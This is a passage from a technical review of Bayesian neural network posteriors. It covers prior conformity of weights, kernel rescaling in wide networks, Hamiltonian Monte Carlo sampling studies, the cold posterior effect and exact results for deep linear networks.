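Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, work out the posterior in this limit for the network

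f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x/√n₀)/√M,

where n₀ is the number of input entries, wᵢ the list of weights into hidden unit i and vᵢ the weight out of it. The activation φ averages to zero under the prior, as the error function (erf) does. The loss is half the sum of squared errors, so the temperature equals the noise variance σ². With standard-normal priors, the data set a single number q, the order parameter, which minimises

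S(q) = q − ln q + (1/M) [ln det(I + qK/σ²) + yᵀ(qK + σ²I)⁻¹y].

The term q − ln q is smallest at q = 1 and measures how improbable other values of q are under the prior. The bracket measures how poorly a Gaussian process with kernel qK fits the targets y. It grows with n but is divided by M, so it vanishes as M grows with the training set fixed, and q = 1 minimizes what remains.

In *Lecture notes*, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) interpret q for linear hidden units as the mean squared outgoing weight. Given these weights, the outputs are exactly Gaussian with covariance qK.

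### How far the weights move

Corti and colleagues then derive the posterior covariance between two weights w_h and w_k into the same unit. Write G for (qK + σ²I)⁻¹ and a for Gy. With the signs that their supplementary derivation gives, the covariance is

δ_hk + (q/2M) Σ G_μν Δ_hk^μν − (q/2M) Σ a_μ a_ν Δ_hk^μν,

where the sums run over all pairs of training examples μ and ν. The first term is the prior value, 1 if h = k and 0 otherwise. The inputs and the activation function determine Δ, which for linear units is −(x_h^μ x_k^ν + x_k^μ x_h^ν)/n₀. The second term then lowers the variance along the training inputs, and the third raises it along one particular combination of them, in which each input has the weight a_μ. For a fixed training set, the factor 1/M removes both corrections as the width grows. In the proportional limit, the sums can grow fast enough to compensate.

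We can illustrate the size of the effect with linear units, for which the theory doesn't involve approximating the activation function. Suppose the n training inputs are perpendicular and scaled so that K is the identity, the targets have size 2, and the noise is negligible. Minimising S then gives q² − (1 − α)q − 4α = 0. The "target direction" in the table is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its target.

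| α = examples ÷ width | Variance of an outgoing weight (q) | Variance of a unit's incoming weights along the target direction | Correlation between the two | KL of one unit's weights, posterior to prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 4.37 | 0.88 | 1.94 |

Each unit's incoming weights shift along the target direction by an amount proportional to its outgoing weight. At α = 1 the shift equals the outgoing weight. Positive and negative outgoing weights are equally common, so the shifts average to zero but add variance to the incoming weights along that direction. For small α, the divergence is about 2α nats per unit, or 2 nats per training example over the whole layer. Because the training set grows in proportion to the width, the divergence per unit doesn't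 shrink as the layer widens, as it would with a fixed training set.

Prior conformity therefore fails for the outgoing weights, whose variance doubles at α = 1. It still holds for a typical incoming weight, because the extra variance lies along only one of n₀ directions. At α = 1, the variance of an incoming weight rises on average by 1/n₀, or 0.1 per cent for 1,000 inputs. If the targets instead have size 1, which is typical of outputs under the prior, then q = 1 at every α and the outgoing weights keep their prior variance. The variance along the target direction still rises to 1 + α.

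Photographs are far from perpendicular to one another, and giving different labels to similar images requires large coefficients a_μ, so larger corrections to the covariance are plausible for such data. Corti and colleagues evaluated their formula for 1,500 CIFAR-10 images, split into even- and odd-numbered classes, with the erf activation and a temperature of 0.001. Each of 25 randomly chosen entries of the correction grew almost linearly with α, and at α = 2 the entries were no longer negligible beside the prior variance of 1. These values are theoretical predictions, not measurements of the weights of sampled networks.

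### Predictions with a rescaled kernel

Although the weights leave the prior, the predictions remain those of a Gaussian process whose kernel is qK instead of K. The shape of the kernel, meaning which inputs count as similar to which, is the same as at infinite width. Substituting qK into the regression formulas gives

mean = k(x)ᵀ(K + (σ²/q)I)⁻¹y,

which is the mean prediction of an infinitely wide network with noise variance σ²/q. When the noise is negligible, q drops out of the mean altogether and only multiplies the variance. In the example with α = 1, the network makes the same mean predictions as an infinitely wide one, with twice the variance, even though its hidden units have changed substantially.

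A different prior variance for the outgoing weights could also explain the predictions. Corti and colleagues conclude that feature learning in these networks, meaning the adaptation of hidden units to the task, is visible in internal quantities but not in the mean prediction. Therefore, if the weights move away from the prior, that is not evidence that the network generalises better.

### The distance between two classes

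The change can also be detected in the hidden activities. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, Corti and colleagues average the hidden activities over each class and compute the squared distance between the two averages. Training changes the expected similarity of any two examples by an amount of order 1/M, which is too small to see in a single pair. But it raises the similarity of examples in the same class and lowers that of examples in different classes, so the changes add up to a finite effect in the squared distance, which sums over all n² pairs and M units.

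For perpendicular inputs with negligible noise and labels of ±1, the squared distance is 4/α under the prior and 4/α + 4 under the posterior. At α = 1, it doubles from 4 under the prior to 8 under the posterior. As α falls towards zero, the 4/α term dominates and the relative change disappears.

On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, the distance between the two classes was greatest at an intermediate temperature. At high temperature the posterior approaches the prior, so there is little extra separation. At low temperature the network fits the last difficult examples, and the classes move closer together again. This account is consistent with the formula for the distance, whose main data-dependent term is the squared gap between the classes' mean outputs, divided by q. The gap cannot grow much once most labels are fitted, but q can keep rising.

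Randomly reassigning the labels almost removed the peak, so the peak depends on a relation between images and labels. It also flattened as α decreased. Other pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and from the handwritten digits of MNIST gave similar curves, but the peak barely emerged when the CIFAR-10 classes were grouped into odd and even. Corti and colleagues compare the peak with earlier observations of gradient descent, in which classes first separate and then approach each other as the network learns the hardest examples. This comparison is an interpretation, because their calculation does not include training dynamics.

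### Several nonlinear layers

*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) extends the rescaled kernel to networks with L hidden layers. Each layer contributes one number q_ℓ, and for a single output, the product of all L numbers multiplies the infinite-width kernel. A trade-off between the prior and the fit to the data again determines their values.

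The derivation rests on the "equivalent Wishart ansatz". A Wishart distribution describes the random table of similarities that independent Gaussian vectors produce, and it holds exactly for the kernel of a linear layer. Baglioni and colleagues assume that the kernels of nonlinear layers fluctuate in the same way once later layers have transformed them. This assumption has to be accurate for rare fluctuations, because the posterior selects them. In a single layer of 200 units, q has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, so q = 2 lies ten standard deviations from the mean. The Wishart formula gives this value a log-probability penalty of 31 nats, while a Gaussian approximation would give 50.

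Baglioni and colleagues measured how rare different kernel values are under the prior by biasing their sampling towards rare values. With erf units, the formula was nearly right, although large kernels were slightly rarer than predicted. With ReLU units, the errors were larger, and unusually large and unusually small kernels were both more common than predicted. The errors grew with depth for both activations. The theory is exact only for deep linear networks.

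The theory still predicted average error well. For erf networks with 200 units per layer trained on MNIST, it accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the training and test errors of posterior samples. Across all experiments, it remained useful up to about ten layers and about a thousand examples, but its predictions deviated systematically when depth and training set were both large. Beyond five layers, the samplers also encountered metastable states, in which a chain can stay for a long time without reaching the rest of the posterior.

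A single scale factor is also specific to fully connected networks with one output. With several outputs, the factor becomes a matrix that couples them. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, pairs of image positions can receive different weights depending on the data. The kernel then changes shape as well as size, so the predictions can differ from those of an infinitely wide network in more than scale.

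### Small-output scaling

The posterior over the hidden-layer weights can differ from the prior even at infinite width if the network's outputs are very small under the prior. Small-output scaling divides the output by a further factor of √M, so typical prior outputs shrink towards zero. Targets of ordinary size are then extremely improbable under the prior, and fitting them requires a large change in the weights.

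For a fixed training set, the noise variance must also shrink as the width M grows. Suppose a network has one linear hidden layer and is trained on a single example with K = 1 and a target of 2. The log prior probability of producing the target falls by about 1.1 nats per hidden unit. With a noise variance of 0.1, fitting the target raises the log-likelihood by only about 20 nats, so a network with hundreds of units stays near the prior and does not fit the example. If the noise variance shrinks in proportion to 1/M, the gain in log-likelihood grows with width too.

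Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, analyse this case with large-deviation theory, which describes how fast the probabilities of rare events fall. They divide the outputs by √M and multiply the loss by M. In terms of the original outputs, this amounts to keeping the noise fixed while the targets grow like √M. The posterior then concentrates on the predictor and kernel that together minimise

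loss + ½ (squared norm of the predictor under the kernel) + (improbability of the kernel).

With a fixed kernel, the last term would be constant and the rest would be ordinary kernel regression. Here the kernel can change if the better fit compensates for the new kernel's improbability. Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that the best kernel differs from the infinite-width one whenever the targets are not all zero. In the single-example case above, with a noise variance of 1/M, the kernel value rises from 1 to about 1.9 at large width. One example is enough to change the kernel because the enlarged loss gives it as much influence as a training set that grows with the network.

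It is less clear how much this adaptation improves predictions. Baglioni and colleagues applied their theory to small-output scaling with n comparable to M and found better generalisation. They attribute the improvement to the variance of the predictions falling as width grows, not to strong adaptation of the mean.

### Priors with heavy-tailed or dependent weights

A different prior can also keep the kernel from converging to a constant. In *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025) give each hidden unit its own random variance, shared by all the weights leaving it. This makes those weights dependent, and they have heavy tails (extreme values are far more likely than under a Gaussian) if the variance does.

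Heavy tails alone do not change the limit. In one model, each unit's variance is a heavy-tailed random number with mean 24, divided by M. By the law of large numbers, the sum of the variances approaches 24 as the layer widens, and the kernel is again constant. In another model, each variance is π²/M² times the square of a half-Cauchy variable, which has no finite mean. The sum then remains random at any width, because a few units dominate it. On average, 20 units have a variance above 0.01, whether the layer has a thousand units or a million.

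The kernel K̂ therefore varies from draw to draw even at infinite width. Conditioning reweights the kernels by the same likelihood factor as for Gaussian priors. That factor cancelled for Gaussian priors because K̂ was practically constant, but here it gives more weight to kernels that fit the targets better, so even a small fixed training set changes the distribution of the hidden layer's similarities. The predictions become a mixture of Gaussian processes, weighted by how well their kernels fit. Apollonio and colleagues checked the limit on three training inputs with hidden layers of 2 to 32 units, and the posterior approached the predicted mixture as the width grew.

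Most individual weights should still keep their prior distribution. A unit chosen in advance is almost never one of the few dominant units, so fixing its weights has a vanishing effect on the likelihood, as in the proof for Gaussian priors. The posterior differs from the prior mainly in the units that turn out to have the largest variances.

### As many examples as weights

In the proportional limit, there are far fewer examples than weights. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the number of examples grows as fast as the number of weights, with hidden width proportional to the number of inputs. The upper bound on the average divergence per weight, −log Z divided by the number of weights, then no longer tends to zero, because −log Z grows at the same rate as the number of weights.

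A "teacher" network with random weights labels Gaussian inputs, and noise is added to its outputs. The "student" has the same architecture and uses the distribution of the teacher's weights as its prior. With relatively few examples, the student learns only combinations of the teacher's weights, in particular the sum over hidden units of vᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ, where wᵢ is the vector of weights into unit i and vᵢ is the weight out of it. Many different sets of hidden units give the same sum, and at most a small share of the student's units resemble the teacher's.

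Above a threshold number of examples, student units begin to align with individual teacher units. The teacher units with the largest outgoing weights are matched first, because they affect the labels most. If the outgoing weights have two different sizes, there are two transitions, and if all are equal, nearly all the units align together. With tanh units, the test error stays flat until the first transition and then drops abruptly. The formulas behind these results are approximate. For a purely quadratic activation with Gaussian weights, they can predict alignment that an exact solution rules out, although the corresponding estimate of log Z is off by less than 1 per cent.

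The marginal distribution of a single weight may not show even this much learning. When all the outgoing weights are equal, swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, so under the exact posterior a student unit is equally likely to match any teacher unit. The marginal of one student weight therefore averages over the corresponding weights of all the teacher's units. Since those weights were drawn from the prior, the marginal closely resembles the prior, even if the posterior almost determines the teacher's full set of units.

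Finding the aligned weights can also be hard. Barbier and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units. With ReLU units and equal outgoing weights, chains started at the teacher's weights stayed aligned, but chains started at random remained unaligned even with enough examples for the aligned solution to dominate the posterior. With tanh units instead, both kinds of chain reached the aligned solution. When training from a random start did find alignment, the time required grew exponentially with the number of inputs. A chain started from the prior can thus make the posterior look closer to the prior than it is.

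## Posteriors sampled from real networks

No formula gives the posterior of an ordinary finite network trained on real data, so researchers have to sample it. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison so far between sampled weights and their prior. They traced prior conformity, a term they coined, to redundancy. Their overparameterised networks have more hidden units than the relation in the data requires, so many different weight settings compute the same function.

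### A linear network with redundant weights

Their simplest example has one input x, M linear hidden units and one output:

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_M b_M) x,

where aₘ is the weight into unit m and bₘ the weight out of it. Every weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ². The network uses 2M weights to represent a single number, its slope. Unlimited data would fix the slope at some value β, leaving only the weights whose products sum to β.

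Each weight still has mean zero, because reversing the signs of aₘ and bₘ together changes neither the slope nor the prior density. The M products are interchangeable and sum to β, so each averages β/M, and this is the covariance between aₘ and bₘ. The variance takes one more step. Given the incoming weights, the slope is Gaussian with variance τ²r, where r is their squared length. Conditioning on the slope therefore multiplies the prior density of r by

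r^(−1/2) × exp(−β²/(2τ²r)).

The first factor has the same effect as dropping one of the M weights from the sum of squares, so it lowers the average of r from Mτ² to (M − 1)τ². The second factor raises the average slightly. For large M, the variance of each weight is approximately

τ²(1 − 1/M) + β²/(τ²M²).

Kobialka and colleagues state without derivation that the variance is τ² + O(M⁻²). That rate is correct for the part that depends on β, but the total variance approaches its prior value more slowly, as 1/M.

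With 100 hidden units, τ = 1 and β = 1, each weight has a posterior variance of 0.99 and a covariance of 0.01 with its partner. The joint distribution has changed far more. If we keep every prior draw whose slope lies within 0.1 of β, the evidence is about 0.008, so the divergence of the posterior from the prior is 4.8 nats. The 200 single-weight divergences add up to only about 0.005 nats, and the divergences of the 100 pairs (aₘ, bₘ) to about 0.015. In the linear model with one training example, the marginals accounted for 1.65 of the 2.4 nats, but here almost all of the divergence comes from dependence among all 200 weights. A histogram of any weight or a scatter plot of any pair would look like the prior, even though the data have narrowed the slope from a prior standard deviation of 10 to within 0.1 of β.

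Wider layers do not reduce the joint divergence, which is 7.1 nats with 10,000 hidden units. This is because the network has no 1/√M factor, so its slope varies more under the prior as M grows, and a sample from the prior is less likely to fall within a narrow target range.

### Splitting a ReLU neuron

ReLU networks have a similar redundancy. Suppose a small network fits the data with a neuron whose incoming weights are w and whose outgoing weight is v. A larger network can replace this neuron with k copies, scaling both w and v in copy m by √ρₘ, where the shares ρₘ are nonnegative and sum to 1. Scaling the incoming weights multiplies the ReLU's activity by √ρₘ, and scaling the outgoing weight multiplies its output by √ρₘ again, so copy m produces a fraction ρₘ of the original output and the copies together reproduce the neuron exactly. The sum of squared weights is also unchanged, so every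 such split has the same posterior density under a Gaussian prior.

Kobialka and colleagues study how the shares are distributed over these equally probable splits. If the splits are drawn uniformly, the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that sum to 1, with all its parameters equal to ½. But a posterior draw never lies exactly on this set of splits, so they consider a thin tube around it. The tube has more volume around copies with larger weights, which raises the parameters to (p + 1)/2 for a network with p inputs. With eight inputs and ten copies, each copy has an average share of 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. Without the correction for the tube, the standard deviation would be 12 points. As the number of copies k grows, a typical weight in a copy shrinks like 1/√k, and the covariance between weights in different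 copies shrinks like 1/k².

This result describes the networks with the smallest weights that fit the data, but posterior draws from a large network are far from them. In the linear example with 100 hidden units and β = 1, the smallest possible squared length is 2, while posterior draws average 198, as expected from the shell argument. Kobialka and colleagues say that their analysis is local and does not determine the full marginals. They also assume that the posterior has substantial mass near the set of smallest-norm solutions, which becomes less plausible as the network grows.

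A follow-up, *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026), considers ReLU networks with one hidden layer in the limit of infinite data. The data then determine the function completely, but the weights remain uncertain. If the network has exactly as many neurons as the function needs, only the order of the neurons remains uncertain in this analysis, and M neurons have M! orders. Extra neurons add a continuous range of ways to split one neuron's contribution among several. Rügamer keeps only the smallest-norm version of each neuron. A fixed Gaussian prior also gives positive density to versions with larger incoming and smaller outgoing weights, so the actual posterior is wider than this analysis implies.

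### Balance between layers

Another of Kobialka and colleagues' results doesn't depend on small weights or on width. In a ReLU network of any depth without biases, multiplying all the weights of one layer by 1.01 multiplies the output by 1.01, whichever layer it is. The average rate at which the loss changes under such a scaling is therefore the same for all layers. For a Gaussian prior with variance τₗ² in layer l, this gives

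(average squared length of layer l)/τₗ² − (number of weights in layer l) = the same value in every layer.

Under the prior that value is zero. If the data raise it to 8, the average squared weight is 3 per cent above its prior value in a middle layer of 256 weights and 50 per cent above it in an output layer of 16. Small layers therefore depart furthest from the prior. The linear network with as many examples as hidden units, analysed earlier in the proportional limit, follows the same rule. The variance of each unit's single outgoing weight rose by 1, and the variances of its n₀ incoming weights rose by 1 in total.

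### Directions the data do not constrain

For deeper networks, Kobialka and colleagues explain prior conformity with a local Gaussian approximation. Let J be the table of derivatives of the network's training outputs with respect to its weights, taken at a well-fitting setting. If the noise variance is σ², the precision matrix of the approximate posterior is

JᵀJ/σ² + I/τ².

As in the linear model, the posterior keeps the prior variance τ² along any direction v that the data do not constrain, which here means Jv = 0.

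To look for such directions in sampled networks with one hidden layer, they grouped hidden units with similar activity on the training data. They then tested whether the outgoing weights within a group could be redistributed while leaving the output nearly unchanged. Larger networks had more of these redundancies, and in large networks they appeared in nearly every posterior sample.

### Millions of samples from small networks

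The main experiments used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 16 units. Kobialka and colleagues trained thousands of networks from different random starts, then ran a Markov chain from each one and kept 1,000 samples per chain. They collected 10 million samples for a regression task on the noise of aircraft wing sections, 8 million for a radar classification task and 1 million for predicting bicycle rentals. They also ran 1,000 chains for a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

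Weights in the middle layers had marginals close to their Gaussian priors. In the first and last layers, many marginals had several peaks or were much narrower than the prior. A much smaller network on the wing-section task had marginals with distinct ridges and gaps. Kobialka and colleagues attribute the exceptions in the first and last layers to biases, which break the scaling symmetry there. Layer size should matter too, since the middle layers have 256 weights each and the last has 16 per output.

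Permutation symmetry hid what the student had learned in the teacher–student networks, and here it hides more in the middle layers than in the first. Reordering the units of two neighbouring hidden layers can move any weight between those layers to any other position, so all 256 weights have the same marginal under the exact posterior. In the first layer, reordering the hidden units mixes only the 16 weights attached to the same input, so weights from different inputs can have different marginals.

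The bicycle network has roughly 1,000 weights and about 12,000 training examples, so prior conformity can appear even in a network with far fewer weights than examples. In such a network, counting the examples does not guarantee that any direction in weight space is unconstrained.

The covariance matrices of the sampled weights showed intricate patterns, and the sampled networks predicted new data well. In a separate benchmark with three hidden layers, their average error on the wing-section task was 0.18, compared with 0.28 for the factorised approximation and 0.27 for a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several independently trained networks. The ensemble did slightly better than sampling on the bicycle task. Kobialka and colleagues conclude that the posterior can still depend on the data when its marginals resemble the prior, unlike the factorised approximation, which can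 ignore the data in wide networks. They attribute prior conformity mostly to averaging over the many directions that leave the likelihood unchanged.

It is less certain how well the chains cover the posterior. Pooling gives every chain equal weight, so if chains stay in the regions where they start, the pooled sample represents each region by how often training reaches it, regardless of its posterior volume. Kobialka and colleagues infer that the posterior is smooth and connected because the pooled marginals have no gaps and predictions improve little after 10 to 20 chains. But a two-dimensional marginal can have no gaps even when the regions are far apart in a 1,000-dimensional space.

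### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on image networks

Five years earlier, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) had used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posteriors of much larger networks. This method treats the weights as the position of a moving particle. It gives the particle a random momentum, follows its path across the loss surface in many small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point. Many samplers save computation by estimating each gradient from a small batch of examples, which biases the result. Izmailov and colleagues computed every gradient on the full training set, which took an enormous amount of computation on 512 specialised processors.

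The CIFAR-10 experiment drew 720 samples of the weights of a 20-layer residual network, 240 from each of three chains. Each sample required about 70,000 steps, and each step required a full pass through the training data. The total was about 50 million passes, compared with at most a few hundred for ordinary training. Another experiment sampled the weights of a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

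The statistic R̂ (R-hat) measures convergence by comparing the variance of all chains pooled with the average variance within each chain. A value near 1 means that the chains agree. For the networks' predictions, R̂ was below 1.1 for 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on IMDB. R̂ was also small for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space.

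For most weights, the estimated posterior standard deviation was close to that of the prior. This agrees with prior conformity, in a network hundreds of times larger than those of Kobialka and colleagues. However, the standard deviation measures only the width of each marginal, not its full shape.

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, averaging the sampled networks' predictions gave an accuracy of about 90 per cent, against 83 per cent for a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 88 per cent for a deep ensemble. All these figures are low for CIFAR-10 because the comparison left out data augmentation, which adds flipped or shifted copies of the training images. The ensemble is the fairer comparison, since it also averages many networks, and the posterior beats it by only one or two percentage points.

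The ranking changed on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur and other corruptions. The sampled posterior and the single SGD network both scored about 71 per cent, while the ensemble scored about 77 per cent.

Prior conformity may explain this weakness. If a pixel is blank in every training image, the first-layer weights attached to it keep their prior distribution exactly. When noise in a test image turns the pixel on, these weights feed random signals into the network. Gradient descent with weight decay would have shrunk these weights close to zero. The same effect arises for any combination of pixels that hardly varies in the training images.

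### Whether the sampler favours small basins

Lucius Bushnaq objects to the study in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. He describes it as finding that Bayesian updating does worse than SGD, which he considers implausible because nothing can do better than an exact Bayesian update. He attributes the result to the chains, which he says jump rapidly between basins (regions of low loss) and spend too much time in small ones. He thinks simple functions that generalise well occupy the large basins, so a sampler that over-represents small basins would make generalisation look worse than it is.

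The sampled posterior was more accurate than a single SGD network on the ordinary test set and about as accurate on the corrupted images.

Even if the sampled posterior had predicted worse than other methods, that would not have shown that the sampler was wrong. Bayesian prediction is optimal on average if the true relation between inputs and outputs is a draw from the prior and the data follow the assumed likelihood. Neither condition is guaranteed for an image classifier with a Gaussian prior on its weights, and corrupted images also violate the assumption that test data resemble training data.

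Bushnaq's objection about convergence is stronger. The posterior is a distribution over weights, and chains that agree on predictions may still not sample each region of weight space in the right proportion, since they could all have the same bias. But the proposed mechanism doesn't fit the evidence. The acceptance rule of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo preserves the posterior exactly, so a chain that moved freely between basins would spend time in each in proportion to its posterior probability, which accounts for the basin's volume. Large values of R̂ indicate the opposite problem, that chains fail to move between regions. So if the samples are biased, the more likely cause is where the chains started.

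Some failure to mix is also harmless. A layer of 16 interchangeable units has 16!, or about 21 trillion, orderings that all compute the same function. Two chains in different orderings can have very different averages for a given weight and still represent the same distribution over functions. The published R̂ values do not distinguish this disagreement from a failure to find large basins with different functions. The accuracy figures are therefore valid for these chains, but the relative volumes of the basins remain untested.

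### Cold posteriors

The claim that the Bayesian posterior predicts worse than SGD comes from an earlier paper, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020). It found that sampled posteriors predicted systematically worse than simpler methods, including single networks trained by SGD. Cooling the posterior, which means raising its density to the power 1/T with a temperature T well below 1, significantly improved predictions for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

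Cooling sharpens both the prior and the likelihood, whereas raising β in soft conditioning strengthens only the loss. With a Gaussian prior, cooling to temperature T is equivalent to multiplying the loss by 1/T and the prior variance by T, so directions the data do not constrain have variance Tτ² instead of τ². In the one-example linear model with 10,000 weights, raising β from 1 to 10 increases the divergence from the original prior only from 2.4 to 3.8 nats. Cooling to T = 0.1 increases it to about 7,000 nats, because all 9,999 unconstrained directions shrink. If networks predict better when cold, good predictions come from weights that, even taken one at a time, do not look like draws from the original prior.

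Several replies attributed the problem to the model. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that common priors greatly overestimate the label noise in datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR, whose labels are high quality. We would learn little from relabelling a training image, and a colder posterior can express that belief better. They point out that in Gaussian process regression, every positive temperature corresponds to an ordinary posterior under a modified prior, though the equivalence is not exact for classification.

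Izmailov and colleagues found little benefit from cooling in their samples and attributed the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation. If flipped and shifted copies carry extra information but the loss still counts each image once, the posterior gives the data too little weight, and cooling partly makes up for it. Augmentation is not the whole explanation, however, because Nabarro and colleagues still found the effect in 2022 after handling augmentation in a properly Bayesian way (recounted in Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*).

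The Gaussian prior itself may be the problem. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2022), Fortuin and colleagues measured the weights of networks trained by SGD. Fully connected networks had heavy-tailed weights, and in convolutional networks the weights at neighbouring positions of a filter were strongly correlated. Building these features into the prior improved predictions. Heavy-tailed priors also reduced the benefit of cooling the posterior in fully connected networks, but correlated priors slightly increased it in residual networks. A network trained by SGD is not a posterior draw, so these measurements do not contradict prior conformity. If the loss is flat with respect to a weight, SGD leaves the weight at its initial value or weight decay shrinks it, while under the posterior it has the full spread of the prior.

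Approximate inference can produce the cold posterior effect even when the prior and likelihood are both correct. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* proves that in linear regression the best factorised approximation has the right mean but, on average over the training inputs, too much predictive variance. In the one-example model with 10,000 weights, treating the weights as independent raised the variance on the training input from 0.09 to almost 1. Cooling the approximation to T = 0.09 corrects this almost perfectly. But it makes predictions far too confident for an input perpendicular to the training input, where it gives a variance of 0.09 and the exact variance is 1. This fits the paper's finding that warm posteriors, with T above 1, can work better on data unlike the training set.

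In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared seven approximate methods under four prior families on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without data augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. Changing the prior family made little difference, even between Gaussian and heavy-tailed priors, while changing the method made a large difference. Cooling markedly improved factorised approximations, had mixed effects on a Gaussian approximation around a single trained network, and had much less effect on methods that represent the posterior by a set of interacting networks. The prior families had fixed scales, and the comparison did not include a long-run sampler such as full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so it does not overturn Fortuin and colleagues' results for sampled networks.

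Cooling also helps outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian versions of deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each action an agent can take. Across five temperatures and 50 random seeds on a set of simplified Atari games, agents with colder posteriors scored higher. These agents begin with very little data, so a badly chosen prior influences them more than it would an image classifier.

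No single cause explains all these results. The best evidence that an uncooled posterior can predict well is still the 2021 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study, although its chains did not fully mix in weight space.

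## Deep linear networks

With sampling, we don't know how much of the posterior the chains missed. In *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, Hanin and Zlokapa (2023) derived the exact posterior distribution of a deep linear network's predictions, for any depth, layer widths and number of training examples.

A deep linear network has L hidden layers but no activation function, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The whole network then acts as a single vector θ:

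f(x) = W_{L+1} ⋯ W₂W₁x = θ·x.

Adding layers to a linear network doesn't let it compute any new functions, but it changes how probable each function is. The weights have the usual Gaussian prior, with a variance of 1 divided by the number of inputs to their layer. The posterior keeps only weights that reproduce every training target exactly. These weights have prior probability zero, so the KL divergence of the weight posterior from the prior is infinite at any depth, and the comparison with the prior has to use the predictions instead.

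### Directions the training data never show

Suppose there are n training examples with n₀ inputs each, and n is smaller than n₀. The training inputs then span only n of the n₀ directions of input space. Hanin and Zlokapa split θ into a part θ∥ within this span and a part θ⊥ perpendicular to it. The outputs on the training set depend only on θ∥, and a perfect fit forces θ∥ to equal θ*, the shortest vector that reproduces all the targets. Splitting a new input x in the same way gives

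f(x) = θ*·x∥ + θ⊥·x⊥.

The first term is the same for every posterior draw and every architecture. The second term averages to zero, because neither the prior nor the data make any direction of θ⊥ more likely than another. Depth, width and data can therefore affect only the length of θ⊥, which determines how widely the predictions vary in directions absent from the training set.

Without hidden layers, the entries of θ are independent Gaussians, so fixing θ∥ leaves θ⊥ with its prior distribution. This is why, in the linear model with one training example, conditioning had no effect on predictions for a perpendicular input.

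Hidden layers make the two parts dependent. In a network with a single hidden unit, θ is the list of the unit's incoming weights multiplied by its one outgoing weight v. If fitting the data requires a large θ∥, a large v becomes more likely, and v multiplies θ⊥ as well. For any number of layers of width M, a representation by Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2024), in *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks*, shows the same dependence:

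θ = √(Q₁Q₂⋯Q_L) × g/√n₀.

Here g is a vector of n₀ independent standard normal numbers, and each Q is the average of M squared standard normal numbers. The Q factors come from multiplying the matrices one at a time, starting at the output. Multiplying a vector by a Gaussian matrix gives a new Gaussian vector whose typical size is proportional to the length of the old one, so each layer contributes one random factor to the length. All the entries of θ share the product q = Q₁Q₂⋯Q_L. Large entries in the observed directions are therefore evidence that q is large, which widens the distribution of the unobserved entries.

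Hanin and Zlokapa's exact formula for the variance is a ratio of two Meijer G-functions, a family of special functions that includes the probability density of a product such as q. The formula holds even for small networks, but it is hard to tell from it how depth, width and data interact, so they also derived approximations for large networks.

### Effective posterior depth

One more quantity describes the data. Let K be the table of scaled dot products x·x′/n₀ between training inputs, and y the list of targets. The signal strength is

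ν = yᵀK⁻¹y/n = n₀|θ*|²/n.

If the inputs are perpendicular and each has squared length n₀, ν is the mean squared target. A network with no hidden layers and weights drawn from the prior would produce targets with ν close to 1, so ν = 4 means the targets are about twice as large as those from such a network.

The shared factor q makes it possible to derive the main result in a few lines. Given q, the training data amount to n independent draws from a Gaussian with variance q, and the mean square of these draws is ν. Their log-likelihood is −(n/2)(ln q + ν/q), apart from a constant. Under the prior, ln q is approximately Gaussian in deep networks. Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, give its mean as −L/M and its variance as 2L/M. An estimate of ln q from n draws has a variance of about 2/n. The ratio of these two variances is

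λ = (2L/M) ÷ (2/n) = Ln/M,

which is the effective posterior depth: the number of hidden layers times the number of examples, divided by the width. (The papers write it as LP/N, with P examples and width N.) If λ is small, the prior determines the scale q much more precisely than the data do. If λ is large, the data determine it.

Maximising the sum of the log prior and the log-likelihood gives ln q = λ(ν/q − 1) for large n. Writing t for ν/q − 1 turns this into Hanin and Zlokapa's theorem. In unseen directions, the posterior variance of the predictions equals the prior variance multiplied by

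ν/(1 + t), where t solves ν = (1 + t) exp(λt).

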